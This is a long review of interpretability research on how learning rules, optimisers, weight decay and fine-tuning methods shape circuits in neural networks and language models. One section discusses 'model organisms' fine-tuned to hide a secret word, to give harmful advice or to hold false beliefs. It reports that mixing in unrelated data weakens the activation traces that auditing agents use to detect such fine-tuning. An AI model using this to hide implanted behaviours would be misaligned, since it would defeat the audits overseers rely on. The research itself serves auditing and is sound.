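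Manning-Coe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about shared features and different encodings, but they changed several settings at once. Sager and colleagues changed only one setting, and they have strong evidence about size but weaker evidence that the algorithm stays the same.

### Equalising credit

Sager and colleagues use "learning rule" to mean a credit assignment algorithm combined with an optimiser. The credit assignment algorithm, usually backpropagation, calculates a learning signal for each weight, and the optimiser, such as Adam, turns these signals into weight changes. A neuron's credit is the signal it receives. In their networks, this is the gradient g_j of the neuron's incoming weights, and the amount of credit is the gradient's length ‖g_j‖.

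Some neurons normally receive much more credit than others. Credit equalisation moves every neuron's amount towards the layer's average, ḡ, before the gradient reaches Adam:

g̃_j = (g_j / ‖g_j‖) · ((1 − β)·‖g_j‖ + β·ḡ)

With β = 0 this is ordinary training, and with β = 1 every neuron receives a gradient of the same size, except that a neuron with no gradient still gets none. The direction of each neuron's gradient doesn't change.

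Suppose a layer has four neurons with credits of 6, 4, 1 and 1, so the average is 3. Full equalisation gives each neuron 3, which halves the first credit and triples the last two. With β = 0.25 the credits become 5.25, 3.75, 1.5 and 1.5.

To measure how many neurons a trained network uses, the researchers look at different weights, the ones that connect each neuron to the next layer. If a_j is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights and n is the number of neurons, the participation ratio is

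PR = (Σ a_j)² / (n · Σ a_j²)

PR is 1 if all the sizes are equal and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. (The IPR from the section on modular addition is instead highest when everything is in one place.) Multiplying PR by n gives the effective number of neurons. If the four neurons have outgoing sizes of 5, 4, 1 and 0, PR is 10²/(4 × 42) = 0.60, or 2.4 effective neurons. If the sizes are 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 2, PR is 0.98, or 3.9 effective neurons.

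### From 154 neurons to 254

The networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 60% of the 961 possible sums. Within each pair, both networks had the same training data, initial weights, loss, optimiser and settings, and the researchers equalised credit in the first hidden layer of one of them. These are averages over three seeds:

| | Ordinary credit | Equalised credit |
|---|---|---|
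| Participation ratio | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Effective neurons (of 256) | about 154 | about 254 |
| Nearly unused neurons | about 84 | 0 |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |

A neuron counts as nearly unused if its outgoing weights are less than a tenth of the layer's average size. Training loss and overall weight size differed by only a few percent between the two conditions.

Outgoing weights can be misleading, because doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The researchers therefore also removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. By this measure, participation rose from 0.42 to 0.80 across eight seeds, or from about 108 neurons to about 205. Equalisation spreads out the computation, though less evenly than the weights suggest.

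In five further runs with ordinary credit, the researchers tracked when the circuit became concentrated. All five networks had fitted their training data by epoch 100, but participation was still at least 0.997, so at that point they looked just as distributed as equalised networks. Participation had fallen to 0.59–0.67 by the time test accuracy reached 95%, between epochs 1,250 and 1,500, and it changed by at most 0.05 afterwards. The circuit therefore became concentrated during the delay between fitting the training data and generalising.

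### Evidence for a shared algorithm

Addition modulo 31 has 15 possible frequencies. Sager and colleagues ranked them by their strength in each network's input weights, then kept or removed some of them and measured test accuracy over five seeds:

| Frequencies | Ordinary credit | Equalised credit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the 8 strongest | 97% | 86% |
| Keep 8 at random | 58% | 64% |
| Remove the 8 strongest | 6% | 23% |
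| Remove 8 at random | 44% | 50% |

Both kinds of network depend on their strongest frequencies, but the equalised networks spread the computation over more frequencies. Both still use the abstract algorithm described in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which works with different numbers of frequencies. The paper's analysis predicts that the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers widens as the number of frequencies grows.

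The checks also rule out the Pizza algorithm, the alternative described in *The Clock and the Pizza*. In a Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two inputs. The checks used a measure that is near 1 when this difference hardly matters. Pizza networks fall below 0.6 on this measure, and every network tested reached at least 0.97.

A third check is less convincing. A sum of cosines, as in the Fourier algorithm, accounted for only 57% of the variation in the ordinary networks' scores and 42% in the equalised networks' scores, compared with 95% in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Sager and colleagues respond that the cosines, fitted to the training sums alone, give the right answer to every held-out sum. But if the fit includes all 15 frequencies, a network that had only memorised its training data would also pass this test.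 The fit averages the network's scores across the training sums, separately for the correct answer, the answer one too high, and so on. In any network that gets its training sums right, the correct answer has the highest average, so the fitted function picks it for every sum.

A negative control would show how informative each check is. The researchers already have suitable networks, which they left out of their circuit comparisons. These networks fitted the training data but stayed near zero test accuracy for 15,000 epochs. Some were trained with feedback alignment, a learning rule that replaces part of the backpropagation calculation with fixed random weights. Running the frequency and cosine tests on these networks would show what results a network without the Fourier circuit gives.

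Because of these failures, the claim that the learning rule leaves the algorithm unchanged applies only to rules under which networks generalise. The failed networks might have generalised with longer training, since networks trained with the optimiser Shampoo took more than 12,000 epochs to generalise after fitting their data. That seems unlikely for feedback alignment. The researchers measured the part of the weights that could shrink without changing the network's answers on the training data. It shrank quickly in networks that generalised, but under feedback alignment it fell only from 27.6 at epoch 750 to 26.6 at epoch 15,000.

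### Switching the rule in a trained network

In a medical crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments one after the other. Sager and colleagues combined this design with branched runs. They trained networks under each rule for 20,000 epochs, long after they had generalised, then copied each network and continued training for 30,000 epochs, with one copy keeping its rule and the other changing to the other rule:

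| First rule | Second rule | Participation at epoch 20,000 | Participation at epoch 50,000 | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Ordinary | Equalised | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| Equalised | Equalised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.975 |
| Equalised | Ordinary | 0.99 | 0.72, still falling | 0.990 |

The copies that kept their rule show the effect of 30,000 more epochs alone. The copy that kept ordinary credit started from the same weights as the copy that switched, trained for just as long and stayed at 0.61, so the switch must have caused the other copy's rise from 0.61 to 0.99. Without this comparison, longer training could have explained the rise, and the concentrated circuit could have been a stage that every network passes through. In separate runs that held one rule for 200,000 epochs, participation ended at 0.605 with ordinary credit and 0.990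 with equalised credit.

This control is needed because equalisation can also affect timing. On a task that combines permutations of five objects, equalisation increased the delay before generalisation from 500 to 900 epochs.

Equalisation took effect much faster than the opposite switch. When the researchers repeated the experiment and measured participation every 100 epochs, equalisation raised it above 0.95 within 300 epochs. After the opposite switch, participation had fallen to 0.67 by the end of the run and was still falling, so it is unclear whether these networks would ever become as concentrated as those that had ordinary credit from the start.

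A network trained from scratch with ordinary credit goes from nearly equal outgoing weights to a concentrated circuit in fewer than 1,500 epochs. A distributed circuit that already solves the task takes at least twenty times as long to become concentrated. So for tens of thousands of epochs, the size of the circuit depends on the network's earlier learning rule as well as its current one.

### Credit relative to weight decay

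Equalisation changes how much credit each neuron receives, which also changes the ratio of credit to weight decay. In these networks, training adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales the total, so a small total produces a step about as large as a big one.

Suppose the decay term for a neuron's weights has size 0.001. If the neuron's credit is 0.01, its steps mostly reduce the error. If its credit is 0.0001, its steps are about as large, but they mostly shrink its weights, and the neuron gradually drops out of use.

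To find out whether the amount of credit or the ratio mattered, Sager and colleagues changed them separately, with five seeds per condition:

| Credit | Ratio of credit to decay | Participation | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.61 | 84 |
| Equalised | As under equalisation | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ordinary | As under equalisation | 0.99 | 0 |
| Equalised | Ordinary | 0.57 | 92 |

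Circuit size followed the ratio in all four conditions. Equal credit had no such effect when the researchers adjusted each neuron's decay to match.

The ratio of credit to decay also helps explain a comparison of optimisers. Sager and colleagues replaced Adam with eight others. Seven (LARS, RMSProp, LAMB, Adafactor, Lion, Muon and Shampoo) produced concentrated circuits, with participation between 0.47 and 0.61. Nero produced a distributed one, at 0.99. They attribute this to Nero's separate rescaling of each neuron's gradient. But Nero also holds the size of each neuron's incoming weights fixed, and they ran it without weight decay, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the rescaling. Adam-mini also rescales each neuron's update separately but leaves the ratio unchanged, and its participation was 0.59. The absence of weight decay may therefore be an important part of why Nero's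 circuit was distributed.

The size of the effect also depends on how weight decay is applied. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, applies it separately from the gradient. With AdamW, participation was already 0.91 under ordinary credit, and equalisation raised it only to 0.96. In a one-layer transformer modelled on the one Nanda and colleagues studied, participation was 0.955 with or without equalisation. So these results don't mean that every Fourier circuit in the literature would have been much larger under another learning rule.

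### Deletion, pruning and transfer

Sager and colleagues tested both kinds of circuit by repeatedly deleting the neuron whose removal lowered test accuracy the most. Accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the concentrated circuit and 61 in the distributed one. A researcher who deleted 30 important neurons from each might conclude that only the network with the concentrated circuit depended on the mechanism.

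Removing the neurons with the smallest outgoing weights first has the opposite result. The concentrated circuit has nearly unused neurons that can be removed without lowering accuracy, so it stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the distributed circuit.

Pruning gives another measure of circuit size. When the researchers repeatedly removed the neuron that mattered least to the training loss, ordinary networks needed 70 neurons to keep 95% test accuracy and equalised networks needed 155. This comparison is slightly unfair because the equalised networks started closer to 95%. When the researchers instead stopped two percentage points below each network's own accuracy, the networks needed 82 and 146 neurons. The ordinary AdamW networks needed only 77 neurons to keep 95% accuracy, even though their participation was 0.93. A figure such as "254 effective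 neurons" therefore describes how evenly the weights are spread, and a much smaller circuit can do the task.

The researchers then fine-tuned addition networks on subtraction, which uses the same frequencies but combines them differently. Networks with concentrated circuits took 640 epochs to reach 90% accuracy, while those with distributed circuits took 1,540, about as long as networks trained from scratch (1,410). Much of the advantage came from nearly unused neurons. In separate runs, deleting these neurons before fine-tuning raised the concentrated networks' time from 652 to 1,204 epochs, compared with 1,480 for networks with distributed circuits.

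The advantage did not extend to every task. Both circuits quickly learned a + b + 7, which requires only relabelling the answers, and both learned multiplication more slowly than a new network did.

He and colleagues used a transfer test to distinguish their three networks. Given the results above, slower transfer is weak evidence of a different algorithm, because two networks can apparently share an algorithm and still differ more than twofold in how fast they learn a related task. But He and colleagues' third network did not combine new facts with old ones at all, which is harder to explain by a lack of spare neurons.

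### Seeds, accuracy and the delay

The main comparison uses only three seeds, but this matters little because the effect is large. Participation differed by about 0.4 between the two rules, and its standard deviation between seeds was about 0.02. A set of ten seeds gave almost the same averages, 0.593 and 0.991.

Having few seeds is a bigger problem for the claim that the algorithm stays the same, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. For the other optimisers, Sager and colleagues checked the algorithm in three seeds, all trained on the same 577 or so sums. This can show that networks with different initial weights learn similar algorithms from those sums, but not from a different selection. One of their comparisons is also not very sensitive. The answer scores of networks trained under different rules had a correlation of 0.43–0.47, about the same as for two ordinary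 networks with different seeds (0.45). Changing the rule therefore seems to matter no more than changing the seed, but correlations this low make it hard to say how much any two of the networks have in common.

The equalised networks made about nine errors on 384 held-out sums, compared with one for the ordinary networks. This gap in accuracy can't explain the difference in circuit size. On multiplication, both kinds of network reached 99.9%, and equalisation still raised participation from 0.43 to 0.99. Both also reached 99.8% on addition when the layers had 2,048 neurons, where participation was 0.17 in ordinary networks and close to 1 in equalised ones. In the crossover, networks that switched to equalisation after generalising became distributed without losing accuracy. The lower accuracy may therefore come from equalising credit while the circuit is forming, rather than from the distributed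 circuit itself.

In another experiment, the learning rule changed circuit size without grokking. The task was sparse parity, here a 20-digit version of the odd-or-even task from Pearce and colleagues. With about 2,000 training examples, the networks generalised without a delay and reached 100% test accuracy under both rules. Equalisation raised participation from 0.15 to 0.96. A researcher who saw a small circuit only in grokked networks would therefore need to check whether those networks had also been trained with a different rule. The researchers checked whether the algorithm stays the same only for modular addition, not for sparse parity.

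### Circuit size in language models

Sager and colleagues found that the way weight decay was applied also made a large difference in a language model with about 30 million parameters. When decay was added to the gradient, 24% of the units in the model's middle layers ended up nearly unused. Balancing each unit's decay against its gradient reduced this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's predictions. With AdamW, 0.9% of the units ended up nearly unused.

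Other work finds that the optimiser affects a network's internal structure. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models pretrained with AdamW have much sparser activations than models pretrained with Muon. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) proves for a simplified model that Muon's representations have a higher effective rank than Adam's at the same loss, so the difference does not arise only because one optimiser has made more progress. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) found that Shampoo's representations in an image task occupied fewer dimensions than those of AdamW or plain gradient descent, even from identical initial weights. But they tuned the settings separately for each optimiser, so the runs may have differed in more than the optimiser. None of these measures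 is the same as circuit size, and differences in them don't show whether the learned algorithms differ.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) measured circuits in language models more directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with comparable pretraining loss. Some of this difference may arise because their main measure of size is the number of nonzero connections. An ordinary model has 100 connections between ten inputs and ten neurons, but a sparse one may have only a few.

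The sparse and ordinary models may share an algorithm on at least one task. In a sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. More text dilutes the average, so they predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may be averaging too. But they could also fail on long lists for other reasons, and only an intervention inside them could show which explanation is right.

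## What fine-tuning adds to a language model

Most of the networks in earlier sections were small enough that researchers could train a second one from scratch for comparison. Few groups can do this with a large language model. Instead, researchers usually fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specialised dataset, and look at what has changed inside it. Comparing the model before and after shows that fine-tuning had an effect, but not which part of the fine-tuning was responsible. In one well-studied case, the narrowness of the training data explains much of the visible change. Comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning are harder to interpret because the two methods differ in several ways.

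### Before and after

Model diffing means comparing a model's internals before and after fine-tuning to see what changed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) suggests that this could be easier than explaining a whole model, because fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and probably changes the model less.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning doesn't show which part of the fine-tuning caused a change. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 polite replies to customer complaints, and a researcher finds a feature that responds to complaints only in the fine-tuned model. The polite replies may have produced it. But the fine-tuning also added many complaints, a new conversation format and thousands of weight updates, so rude replies might have produced the same feature. To test whether politeness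 mattered, the researcher would need to fine-tune a second copy of the original model on rude replies to the same complaints.

Biderman and colleagues note that data a model sees later in training have a larger influence on its behaviour. Some of the effect of fine-tuning data may therefore come from the model seeing them last.

### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The change that fine-tuning makes to a model sometimes points to its cause. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers have trained to have a known unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as ones about baking cakes. Six had trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference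 for cats from training on sequences of numbers. The models had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the result over all samples.
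3. Translate this average difference into words. One way is the logit lens. Another, called Patchscope, inserts the difference into a prompt that consists of repeated words and records which word the model predicts next.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary requests, and see how its answers change. This is called steering.

Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary" for the model with false beliefs about cakes. When the researchers steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

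To test how informative the differences are, the researchers gave them to an investigating agent (GPT-5), which had to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. A second language model, given the correct answer, graded the agent's description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
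|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to each model | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to each model, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and replacing GPT-5 or the grader with other leading models made no clear difference. The abstract's claim of a more than 30-fold gain on specific details is less precise because it depends on the 1% in the last row.

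If a model trained on text about cakes shows a trace about cakes, that is good evidence that the data were responsible, since extra training on arbitrary text would be unlikely to produce it. The researchers also compared some fine-tuned chat models with the original base models. That difference includes the effects of both chat training and the narrow fine-tuning, but the agent identified the narrow topic about as well as before. It would therefore have been wrong to attribute the whole difference to chat training, because its most readable part came from the narrow fine-tuning.

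### Testing whether the traces come from overfitting

If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards cakes at all times, even before a text gives it any reason to. The researchers suspected that the traces were this kind of overfitting. To test it, they removed the constant difference δ from the fine-tuned model:

h_new = P·h_original + (I − P)·h_finetuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

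The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ. The intervention replaces that part with its value in the original model and leaves the rest unchanged. It resembles an interchange intervention, except that the replacement comes from another model instead of another input.

If the models have overfit, this should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on ordinary text. The loss on the fine-tuning data clearly rose in all three models tested. The loss on ordinary text fell in a Qwen and a Llama model. It rose slightly in a Gemma model, but so did the loss in a control that used differences between random activations, so the Gemma result is inconclusive.

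The researchers then fine-tuned models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with varying amounts of unrelated web text. Adding 4,000 web samples weakened the traces substantially. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. With 80,000, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than the models' normal answers were.

This experiment also helps rule out additional training steps as the explanation. The number of documents with false facts stayed the same, so adding web text made training longer, assuming the same number of passes through the data, but the traces became weaker.

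Mixing in web text can also interfere with learning. In the Llama model, the traces disappeared with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. This trade-off was much milder in the other two models, so weaker learning probably doesn't fully explain why the traces disappeared.

Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace, and training on a moderately specialised domain left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. The strong traces therefore seem to come from narrow data rather than from fine-tuning in general. An interpretability method that works on a narrowly trained model organism may thus fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour from varied data. The researchers recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set, but caution that other artefacts may remain.

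### Features that seemed to exist only in the chat model

A method of comparison can also create differences of its own. Researchers often describe an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature is a direction that ideally stands for one concept. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models. For each input x, it calculates a strength f_j(x) for every feature j. Both models share these strengths, but each has its own direction d_j for the feature:

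h_base(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x)·d_j,base + b_base
h_chat(x) ≈ Σ f_j(x)·d_j,chat + b_chat

The terms b are constants. If a feature's base direction has length zero, the crosscoder doesn't use it to reconstruct the base model, and the feature looks specific to the chat model. Researchers measure this with the relative difference in length:

Δ = ½·(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A value of 1 means only the chat model uses the feature, and 0.5 means both directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues label features above 0.9 "chat-only".

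The original crosscoder's training loss includes a penalty, Σ f_j(x)·(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖), to keep few features active. Minder and colleagues show two ways this penalty can make shared features look chat-only.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a short direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its direction has a true length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. For each model, training sets the crosscoder's length d to minimise (true length − d)² + 0.8·d. The minimum is at the true length minus 0.4, or at zero if that would be negative. This gives 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so Δ is 1 even though both models have the feature.

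In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one concept twice, as a separate feature for each model. A shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds 2 to the penalty. Two separate features of length 1 also add 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared version. Minder and colleagues found pairs like this, in which a chat-only and a base-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

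Their diagnostic, called Latent Scaling, checks whether a chat-only feature also helps to explain the base model. It finds the multiple β of the feature that best fits the base model's activations:

β_base = the β that minimises Σ ‖β·f_j(x_i)·d_j,chat − h_base(x_i)‖²

It then calculates β_chat the same way and takes the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 suggests the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests both models have it equally. To find the cause of a false label, the researchers repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. If the feature appears in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstructed part, other features represent the same concept.

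Minder and colleagues applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Most of the 3,176 features that the original crosscoder labelled chat-only failed. To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a feature's base direction, but storing a concept twice uses two of the limited places in the batch. Most chat-only features from the new crosscoder passed the test.

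The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat-only features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. With the repaired crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap at the start of an answer, while the other half closed only 6%. With the original crosscoder, the high-Δ half had no such advantage.

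Even a feature that passes these tests may not come from the part of chat training that a researcher has in mind. About 40% of the repaired crosscoder's chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Other fine-tuning that used the same markers might produce some of these features. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs.

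### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

A comparison of two fine-tuned models can say more about causes than a comparison of one model with its earlier self. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate answers written by someone else. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from a reward, for example for reaching the correct result. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained the same starting models in both ways on a set of 47,000 maths problems. They say that any differences must therefore come from the training method, but several other factors also differed. The accuracies in this table are for Qwen3-4B:

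| Factor | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Same | Same | Yes |
| Problems | Those with a correct solution from the teacher | All 47,000 | Nearly |
| Passes through the data | One | One | Yes |
| Text the model learns from | Solutions by a larger model | Its own attempts, eight per problem | No |
| Updates per batch | One | At least two | No |
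| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | No |
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 68.4% | 77.0% | No |
| Distance from the starting model | Not controlled | Not controlled | No |

The two methods differ by definition in their training texts, but they don't have to differ in learning rate. A learning rate fifty times lower could by itself keep a model closer to its starting point.

Shi and colleagues used crosscoders to compare each trained model with the original. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that seemed specific to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced few. However, they trained their crosscoders with the same kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, and report no Latent Scaling check. If supervised fine-tuning moderately changes the strength of many features, the shrinkage caused by this penalty could make some of them look entirely new. Supervised fine-tuning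 may still add more features than reinforcement learning, but how many it adds is uncertain.

The researchers also ranked the 50 most specific features at five checkpoints. The lists overlapped heavily under supervised fine-tuning but hardly at all under reinforcement learning, and the researchers interpret the low overlap as continual reorganisation. A simpler possibility is that few features differ much from the original model, so small fluctuations could decide which ones make the top 50. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that feature numbers from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond.

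They then looked for features that help the model trained on maths answer other kinds of questions. They selected questions that the original model got wrong and the reinforcement-learning model got right, and kept the features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across all five tasks. This left 50 features in one model and 16 in another. Switching these features off in the reinforcement-learning models made 14–46% of the selected answers wrong. Amplifying them in the original models corrected 13–56% of the answers those models had got wrong.

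These numbers are hard to interpret because the original model was wrong on every selected question, so any disturbance that changes its answers will make some of them right. On PIQA, another test, each question has two options, so random guessing would correct about half of the answers. Amplification corrected 28% and 33%. Amplifying the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain is specific to these features.

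More importantly, these experiments don't show that the features are specific to reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues chose them by comparing the reinforcement-learning model with the original, and tested them only in those two models, so supervised fine-tuning might have strengthened them as well. Amplifying the features works in the original model, which also suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened them rather than created them. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about small models trained to play tic-tac-toe, which mainly became better at using information already in the input.

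### Matching accuracy and distance

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. It measured how similarly each fine-tuned model and the original organised a set of Wikipedia paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The two methods used overlapping ranges of learning rates, so the learning rate alone is less likely to explain the difference. But equally accurate models can still be at very different distances from the original.

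In one small image task, a network is given a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so for a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. A network that always outputs 0 for even digits is correct on them every time, and so is one that spreads its answers over all five. If the original network, before fine-tuning, also spread its answers, the second network is much closer to it. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every answer and grows as the probabilities diverge.

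On this task, the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much of an earlier task networks forgot, whichever method had trained them. In language models it accounted for 71%. Supervised fine-tuning on correct labels, calculated to keep a network as close as possible to the original, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. A supervised model trained on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that model. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from training on answers that are already likely under the model, not from the use of rewards itself.

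*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared how much different training methods changed a model's internal representations of concepts relevant to alignment. Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on KL divergence changed them less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but more than reinforcement learning. However, matching the KL divergence may not be enough to match the models' internals, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the relationship between forgetting and changes in activations differed between training objectives.

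An earlier study had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sparsity came from bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away very small updates. When they used a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared a model's circuits of attention heads before and after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of the heads in the original circuit, and supervised fine-tuning kept about 52%. The original circuit contained 52% of all heads, so some overlap would occur by chance. The new circuits contained 51% of all heads after reinforcement learning and 46% after supervised fine-tuning, and random selections of those sizes would include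 the same percentages of the original circuit on average. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 17 percentage points above chance, and supervised fine-tuning about 6. Circuits can also differ between runs of the same training recipe, as the next section describes.

The larger problem is that the reinforcement-learning run started from the supervised model, so it had more training in total. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may restore parts of the original circuit, but further supervised training might have done the same. To find out, they would have to continue the supervised run for as many updates as the reinforcement-learning run received.

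### Whether grokking is the right rival explanation

In the small networks of earlier sections, a long delay before generalisation (grokking) could make a mechanism look specific to one regime. This is less likely in fine-tuned language models. In their position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking typically occurs only on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. They report that attempts to observe it in realistic settings had failed, and that researchers had produced it with other kinds of data only by greatly enlarging the initial weights. Later experiments could change this conclusion.

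The fine-tuning runs in this section are also unlikely to produce grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer for thousands of passes through the same data after it had memorised them. Shi and colleagues used each problem only once during supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models for one or two passes, without the weight decay that drives grokking in many experiments. Grokking would be more plausible in a model fine-tuned for hundreds of passes on a small dataset.

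Models can keep changing without a visible grokking curve. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite studies in which networks became more robust to adversarial inputs, or better at handling unfamiliar kinds of data, after ordinary validation performance had levelled off. The more likely rival explanation for a change during fine-tuning is therefore that extra gradient steps on any data would have caused it.

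Extra training on arbitrary text is a poor explanation for a trace that reveals the topic of the fine-tuning data, but a much better one for a change in circuit size or in the number of new features, since almost any further training will alter these to some extent. Researchers can measure that effect by giving a copy of the original model the same number of updates on ordinary text. The section on study design describes this form of sham training.

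## How much circuits differ between runs of one training recipe

Two networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds can end up with different circuits. A researcher who compares one network from each of two regimes could therefore find a difference even if the regimes have the same effect. To attribute the difference to the regimes, the researcher has to show that it is larger than the differences between seeds within one regime.

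Circuit size varies noticeably between seeds. Some of this variation comes from how researchers define size. Circuits that look different can still carry out the same computation.

### Thirty networks with perfect accuracy

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured this variation in networks small enough to test completely. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read input one symbol at a time and carry information forward in hidden units. Each network had six hidden units and read six binary digits, answering after each digit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. The networks differed only in their random seeds, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy.

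The researchers located the circuits with interchange interventions. Suppose a network has read 110, and they overwrite some of its hidden units with the values those units take after the network reads 100. The network then reads 010. Without the swap, it should answer "odd", because 110010 contains three 1s. If the overwritten units store the running answer, it should now answer "even", as it would for 100010, which contains two 1s.

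The success rate μ_S is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer when the researchers overwrite the set of units S. They calculated it for every possible set of units and all 512 combinations of digits. Circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ }

With τ = 0.9, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one. Circuit size differs in 219 of the 435 possible pairs of these networks, so a study with one network per regime would have about an even chance of finding a difference in circuit size between two identical regimes.

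### Why circuit size jumps

Success rates vary continuously, but circuit size changes only in whole units. When the best pair's success rate falls from 0.901 to 0.899, the circuit grows from two units to three, even though the network has hardly changed.

He, Wu and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They used indirect-object identification, a task in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They tested GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, and five models of the same architecture, all trained with another recipe and differing only in random seed. At the last word of the prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the outputs the same heads produced on a prompt that repeats the other name. They counted a swap as successful if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

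| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at τ = 0.9 | Size at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |

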